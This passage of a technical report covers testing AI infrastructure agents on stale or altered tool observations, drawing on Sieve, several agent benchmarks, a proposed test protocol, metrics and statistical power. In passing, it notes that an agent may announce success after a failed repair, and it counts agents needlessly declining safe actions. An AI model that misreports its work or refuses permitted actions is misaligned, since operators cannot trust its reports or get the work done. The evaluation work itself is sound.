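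Both designs need the platform to detect conflicts and inform the agent. CloudWeaver then holds the request back, while CoAgent lets the write take effect and relies on the model to repair any damage. The better choice depends on whether the damage can be repaired. A wrong image on a canary without traffic wastes a few seconds, so the model can handle it. If an action would delete the only copy of the payroll, a 5% chance of misjudgement is far too high, and even CoAgent makes irreversible actions wait.

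Neither system can satisfy two incompatible intentions. The outcome may depend on which request arrives first with CloudWeaver's locks, and it depends on the order fixed at the start with CoAgent. Under CoAgent, the virtual machine remains if the replacing agent comes second and is gone if that agent comes first. If one agent is trying to delete the machine because an attacker has broken into it, the order of arrival is a poor way to decide whether the machine stays. Somebody responsible for the machine has to set the priority, and the agents need to receive it before they start.

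## How should an agent be tested under delayed or altered observations?

The live-cluster benchmarks described earlier change the system along with the agent's view of it, so they can't show how much harm an outdated view does on its own. To measure that, a tester has to run the same task on the same system and change only what the agent reads. Researchers already do something close to this with Kubernetes controllers.

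### How Sieve tests controllers

In another case of the partial histories mentioned earlier, the Kubernetes scheduler missed the deletion of a node and kept trying to place pods on it. Random failures rarely produce the combination of events behind such a bug, so Sun and colleagues proposed testing components by controlling which changes each one receives and when.

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers*, describe the resulting tool, Sieve. It confronts a controller with three kinds of state:

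- **Intermediate states.** Sieve crashes the controller between two updates that belong together. The RabbitMQ controller, for example, enlarges a disk by recording the new size and then requesting it. After a crash between these steps, the restarted controller found the new size on record and never made the request.
- **Stale states.** Sieve freezes one of two API servers and later connects the controller to it, which causes the time travel described earlier. In one test, a user shut down a MongoDB database and created a new one with the same name. The frozen server still showed the old database as marked for deletion, and the controller deleted the new one's pods and storage. It should have compared unique IDs as well as names.
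- **Unobserved states.** Sieve withholds a change until a later one has cancelled it. This reproduces the earlier case of a controller that never releases a pod's storage because it missed the deletion mark. The leftover storage also kept new pods from joining the database.

Sieve first records every notification the controller receives and every update it makes during undisturbed reference runs. To test for stale states, it then looks for a notification that led the controller to delete something and a later change that conflicts with that deletion, such as the creation of a new object with the same name. Each match becomes a test plan in which the controller receives the old notification again after the later change. The basic rules would have produced about 144,000 plans for the MongoDB controller. Sieve cut these to 584, largely by dropping notifications that the controller had not used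 shortly before an update.

This precise timing finds bugs that random testing would almost certainly miss. One bug appears only if the controller crashes within a 0.7-millisecond window of a 440-second run. A single crash at a random moment would hit that window about once in 630,000 runs.

After each disturbed run, Sieve compares the final cluster with the reference run, ignoring fields that normally vary between runs, such as IP addresses and timestamps. It also compares how often each object was created and deleted, because a run can cause damage and still end in the correct state. In one run, a controller deleted the proxy that connects users to a database, then recreated it once its view was up to date. The final state was correct, but the database had been unavailable until the proxy was restored.

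Sieve found 46 new bugs across ten widely used controllers, and developers had confirmed 35 of them when the paper appeared. Nineteen were stale-state bugs, 11 came from intermediate states and 7 from unobserved states. The other nine could also occur in undisturbed runs. Sieve found 28 of the bugs by comparing final states, 17 from the counts of creations and deletions, and one from an error log. Of the 227 test failures Sieve reported, eight (3.5%) were false alarms. This rate doesn't measure how many bugs Sieve missed.

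### What has to change for language-model agents

Rerunning a Sieve plan reproduces the same bug because a controller's actions depend only on its view of the cluster, but agents are less predictable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, with random sampling switched off where the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in every run. They score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so an agent that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36.

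A direct copy of Sieve would produce many false alarms because an agent's results vary between runs. If an agent succeeds in 80% of runs regardless of what it reads, a successful reference run will be paired with a failed disturbed run 16% of the time by chance. A test of agents therefore has to compare success rates over many runs.

The same caution applies to measurements of delay. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) delayed a single model call by one second. A small program with two agents finished about 1.05 seconds later on average, while ChatDev, in which several agents write software together, finished about 48 seconds later. The paper attributes the larger delay to effects that spread through later calls, but two undisturbed runs of ChatDev might also differ by that much.

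Agents can also solve the same problem in several acceptable ways. One may end an outage by reversing a release and another by adding memory, leaving the system in different final states. A tester therefore needs written conditions for an acceptable outcome, like the programs that check repairs in *SREGym*, but people forget some conditions. In one Sieve test, the MongoDB controller failed to create a security certificate and fell back to insecure connections. Sieve detected the missing certificate, but none of the controller's own 71 tests checked for it. A tester could sensibly combine the two methods, using written conditions for the part of the system the agent has to repair and Sieve's comparison for everything the agent had no reason to change.

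Sieve can discard most test plans because a controller responds to a notification in the same work cycle or the next. But an agent may act on its fortieth turn using a list it read on its third, so a tester can't assume that an old reading had no effect on the action.

An agent can also repeat a query, try another tool or ask a person. Repeating the query once reveals the true state if the test alters only one reply, but doesn't help if the test alters every reply. Tests that differ in this way measure different abilities, even if their designers call both conditions "stale".

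No published study seems to apply Sieve's method to a language-model agent on a live cluster, though one may well exist in such a fast-moving field. The parts needed for such a study are available. *NetArena* (2025) has agents repair network faults in clusters that run on kind, a program that simulates a Kubernetes cluster on one machine and which Sieve also uses. *KubeIntellect* (2025) ran an agent system on a live cluster of four machines with 170 pods, but measured its speed, resource use and coordination, not its response to an altered view. *SREGym* could also provide the live environment.

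### What existing benchmarks alter

Several benchmarks already alter what tools return to an agent, but mostly in ways that show that something is wrong.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests agents on 20 tasks, such as booking a flight or processing a return. At the fault level used in the main experiments, 17.5% of tool calls go wrong, and 15% of those return outdated data. That is 2.6% of all calls, or roughly 25 outdated replies in the 240 runs with faults per model. Gupta doesn't report the effect of outdated replies separately.

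Gupta does test three other faults separately, with 80 runs for each. The agents succeeded in 79 runs with only timeouts, 78 with only partial responses and 75 with only rate limits, compared with 77 with a mixture. He concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but the two-run difference between rate limits and the mixture could easily be chance. He also reports that a simple agent recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it encountered. This count includes only explicit errors, so it doesn't show whether the agent recovered from outdated data.

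*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with five kinds of tool noise: failed calls, incomplete responses, wrong information, misleading content and irrelevant extra material. It reports an average drop in accuracy of up to 20.8%. Failed calls did the most damage, and noise in the middle of a run did more damage than noise at the start or end. A model generated the noise from instructions optimized to make a strong agent fail while keeping each task solvable, so the results are closer to a worst case than to normal operation.

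None of the five kinds is defined as outdated data. The closest is wrong information, but an outdated record was once true and is usually internally consistent. The benchmark's strictest score also rejects any run with a faulty intermediate step. That would be too harsh for infrastructure tests, because an agent that is briefly misled, reads again and then acts correctly has done no harm.

Rabanser and colleagues made tool calls fail with a probability of 20% and separately changed the format of tools and data. They score robustness as

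robustness = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)

Most models scored close to 1 for both changes. Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 13 agents on airline customer-service tasks. Their scores for faults range from 0.81 to 1.00, and seven agents scored 1.00.

This seems to contradict *AgentNoiseBench*, where failed calls were the most harmful noise. One likely reason is that retrying helps more in the Princeton test. If each call fails independently with a probability of 20%, a second attempt works 80% of the time, whereas noise designed to defeat an agent may persist. The Princeton score can also hide harm, because tasks the agent completes only with faults offset tasks it fails only with faults.

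Good results with failed calls don't show that an agent can handle outdated answers, because the signs and the remedies differ:

| What the tool returns | What the agent can notice | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| An error or timeout | The failure itself | Trying again |
| A current answer, but late | The delay, if the harness shows the time | Waiting |
| A random or corrupted answer | Perhaps a contradiction | Comparing several readings |
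| An old answer in valid form | Nothing, unless it carries a date or version | A current reading, or a write-time check |
| An answer without the decisive field | Perhaps that the field is missing | Another tool or a person |

A benchmark that delays observations has to specify whether the tool reads the system before or after the delay. A tool that waits a minute and then reads the system gives a current answer, while one that reads the system at once and delivers the answer a minute later gives an answer that is a minute old.

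Slow actions pose a different problem, because an accurate observation may show a change that is still in progress. *Learning to Wait* (2025) simulates Kubernetes commands that take time to finish, such as enlarging a database cluster to five copies, which takes 55 seconds on average. An agent that checks after 20 seconds may correctly see that the copies aren't ready and repeat the command. This is harmless if the command sets the number to five, but if it adds two copies, the cluster can end up with too many.

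Other benchmarks change the system itself. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) places 26 changes to rules, permissions, resources and other conditions within sequences of 16 to 32 tasks, which makes it suitable for testing whether agents hold on to outdated lessons. In EnvOS, the framework used for the clinic and insurance experiments described earlier, the record changes in every main condition, and only the information on the final page differs. Kadu and colleagues note that their results therefore can't show how much harm the change itself does.

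### A test protocol

A test for infrastructure agents could combine Sieve's method with safeguards from these benchmarks. The disk clean-up described earlier serves as an example.

To choose which reading to alter, the tester records several undisturbed runs and notes which readings come before each destructive write. Because runs vary, the harness should alter the reading when a chosen event occurs, such as the agent's first query about disk 7, rather than at a fixed step number. It should also record that the model received the altered reply. Some runs will never reach that event, so the tester has to decide in advance how to count them. Kadu and colleagues counted such runs as failures in the insurance experiment and replaced them in the clinic one.

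**Alter the tool result, not the system.** For the disk, this takes four steps:

1. Query the disk while no machine uses it, and save the reply.
2. Attach the disk to a machine and write data to it.
3. Start every run from a copy of this new state.
4. Return the current reply in the fresh condition and the saved reply in the stale one.

In both conditions, all writes go to the real test system. The saved reply should be complete, because editing a single field can produce a state that never existed. If another tool's list of machines still shows disk 7 as attached, the agent has evidence that contradicts the saved reply. This may be realistic, but the tester should record it, because the agent can then detect that the reply is outdated.

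Sieve avoids such contradictions by freezing a whole API server. That may not work for an agent, because an ordinary Kubernetes query requests the most recent data. A frozen server might delay the reply or fetch the current state instead of returning the old state. Replaying saved replies in the harness is simpler.

**Age and missing fields should be varied separately.** The tester can present the same saved reply as ten seconds, ten minutes or a day old. If the agent behaves differently, the displayed age is the reason. If the agent sees no sign of elapsed time, the three conditions are identical and one is enough. To test missing information, the tester can leave out the attachment field or cut the list short. An empty attachment field means that no machine uses the disk, but a missing field leaves that unknown, so an agent that treats them alike will eventually delete a disk that is in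 use.

Changing many conditions at once makes test results hard to interpret. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had five models play a grid game with a limited view, misread tiles, unreliable moves and changing rules. With all these conditions present, Gemini 3 Pro won most often on the small and large grids and Gemini 3 Flash on the medium one. They call the rankings unstable, but the lead on the small grid was 50% to 48%, a difference of one game out of 50. They also varied one factor at a time, but with only five games per setting, these tests could detect only very large effects.

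**Pair invalidating changes with harmless ones.** If every altered case is dangerous, an agent that never deletes anything gets a perfect score. ShiftGuard avoids this with its paired changes, and EnvOS includes changes to unrelated records. For the disk, the saved reply can stay the same while the real system differs:

| Change since the saved reply | Right outcome | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
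| None | Delete the disk | Leaving it in place |
| Someone edited a label | Delete the disk | Leaving it in place |
| Someone attached it and wrote data | Keep the disk | Deleting it |

**Reports should state whether fresh information is available.** A repeated query could return the current state, return the old reply or fail. If it returns the current state, the test shows whether the agent looks again and uses what it finds. If it returns the old reply and no other source is available, the agent can only leave the disk alone, ask a person or rely on a write-time check. Reports should separate these settings because only the first gives the agent a chance to correct its view.

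The tester should score the final system state and not rely only on the agent's report, since an agent may announce success after a failed repair. The tester should also evaluate each write at the moment it took effect, because the final state can hide temporary damage, as with the deleted proxy. The agent should not have to read the system again to pass, because a condition check in the backend can prevent the same error that rereading would.

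The tasks and the grading system themselves need testing. Before running any model, Kadu and colleagues run scripted agents through each task. A script that uses the current value must succeed, and one that relies on the old value must fail. This exposes tasks that are impossible or that an agent can pass without noticing the change. They also fed deliberately corrupted records to their grading system. It accepted none of the 26 in one set, but it caught only 25 of 39 in another from an external generator. Simple log checks caught 4 of those 39. Even careful automatic grading can miss errors, so people should inspect a sample of runs.

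### What to measure

One success rate isn't enough, because an agent can trade one kind of error for another. At least six measures are useful:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Unsafe writes | Share of runs with an invalidating change in which an unsafe action took effect |
| Needless blocks | Share of attempted safe actions that a check stopped |
| Safe completion | Share of runs that reach the right final state without an unsafe write |
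| Refreshes | New readings per run, and whether they came before the decisive write |
| Escalations | Share of runs in which the agent asked a person, separately for safe and unsafe actions |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls and time per run |

Testers should count attempted unsafe writes separately from completed ones. AWS refuses to delete an attached disk, so an agent that tries to delete one causes no damage. The number of attempts therefore reflects the agent's judgement better than the number of completed unsafe writes, which also depends on the backend. Running the test with and without write-time checks would show how much protection comes from the agent and how much from the checks. Testers should also count the safe actions that the agent itself declined, since the checks did not cause those refusals.

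The table should include overhead because preventing stale reads can slow a system down. The developers of the database HBase once fixed a stale-read bug by forcing a refresh before every operation of a certain kind. According to Sun and colleagues' paper on partial histories, someone reported the resulting slowdown right after the fix went in.

The rate of unsafe writes in the test is not the rate to expect in use, because the tester decides how often the system changes during the test. Suppose an agent deletes the disk in 40% of test runs with an invalidating change. In the earlier example, such a change occurs in 2% of two-minute gaps and 26% of thirty-minute gaps, so the agent would make an unsafe deletion after about 0.8% of two-minute gaps and 10% of thirty-minute gaps. This assumes that the agent behaves the same way after both gaps and that the test cases resemble real ones.

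### How much can the results show?

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and an agent does each one once with a fresh view and once with a stale view. It fails 15 tasks only with the stale view and 4 only with the fresh view. The other 81 have the same outcome in both runs, so the stale view lowers the success rate by 15 − 4 = 11 percentage points.

McNemar's exact test shows whether chance could easily explain this. It uses only the 19 tasks with different results. If the view made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 4 is

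p = 2 · [C(19,0) + C(19,1) + C(19,2) + C(19,3) + C(19,4)] / 2¹⁹ = 2 · 5,036 / 524,288 ≈ 0.02

Here C(19,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 19 tasks. The loss is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval of 3 to 19 points. With half as many tasks and a split of 8 to 2, p would be 0.11.

The 4 tasks that failed only with the fresh view matter as much as the 15 that failed only with the stale one. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task regardless of its view, about 16 of 100 tasks will fail only with the stale view and another 16 only with the fresh one. Reporting only the first group would make ordinary variation look like harm from staleness. For the same reason, the old reading may not have caused all 15 failures.

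Repeating each task several times would show which tasks the stale view affects. Branching both runs from the same point, as in the refresh experiments, removes variation from before the alteration. However, running 20 tasks five times each gives much less information about other tasks than running 100 different tasks once. A simple way to account for this is to calculate each task's success rate under each view, then compare these rates across tasks.

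A test of 100 tasks under two views, with five runs of each combination, needs 1,000 runs. At ten minutes per run, that is 167 machine-hours, about two and a half times as long as Sieve took for the slowest of its ten controllers. On 11 machines, the number Sieve used, the test would take about 15 hours. There would also be the cost of using the model.

A very small test can't give a clear result even when every difference is in the same direction. In the insurance experiment by Kadu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview succeeded on five of ten tasks when it was shown the current policy again and on none when it wasn't. All five differences favoured showing the policy, but p was 0.06. At least six differences in the same direction are needed for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

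When an agent is tested under many conditions, some differences will look significant by chance. Claude Sonnet 5 gained eight tasks and lost none in the same experiment (p = 0.008), but that result was no longer significant after Kadu and colleagues corrected for all twelve tests in their paper. A test that varies the age of observations, the missing fields and the model can involve dozens of comparisons, so the tester should choose the main one before seeing any results.

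An agent that makes no unsafe writes in testing may still make them in use. Suppose an agent makes none in 300 independent trials with an invalidating change. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The trials therefore rule out rates well above 1%, but not a rate near 1%. In general, zero events in n independent trials give an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n on the true rate. To lower that limit to 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 trials with no unsafe writes.

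The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 trials are 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the agent behaves the same way in every run of a scenario, there are effectively only 30 trials. The upper limit is then about 10% of scenarios.
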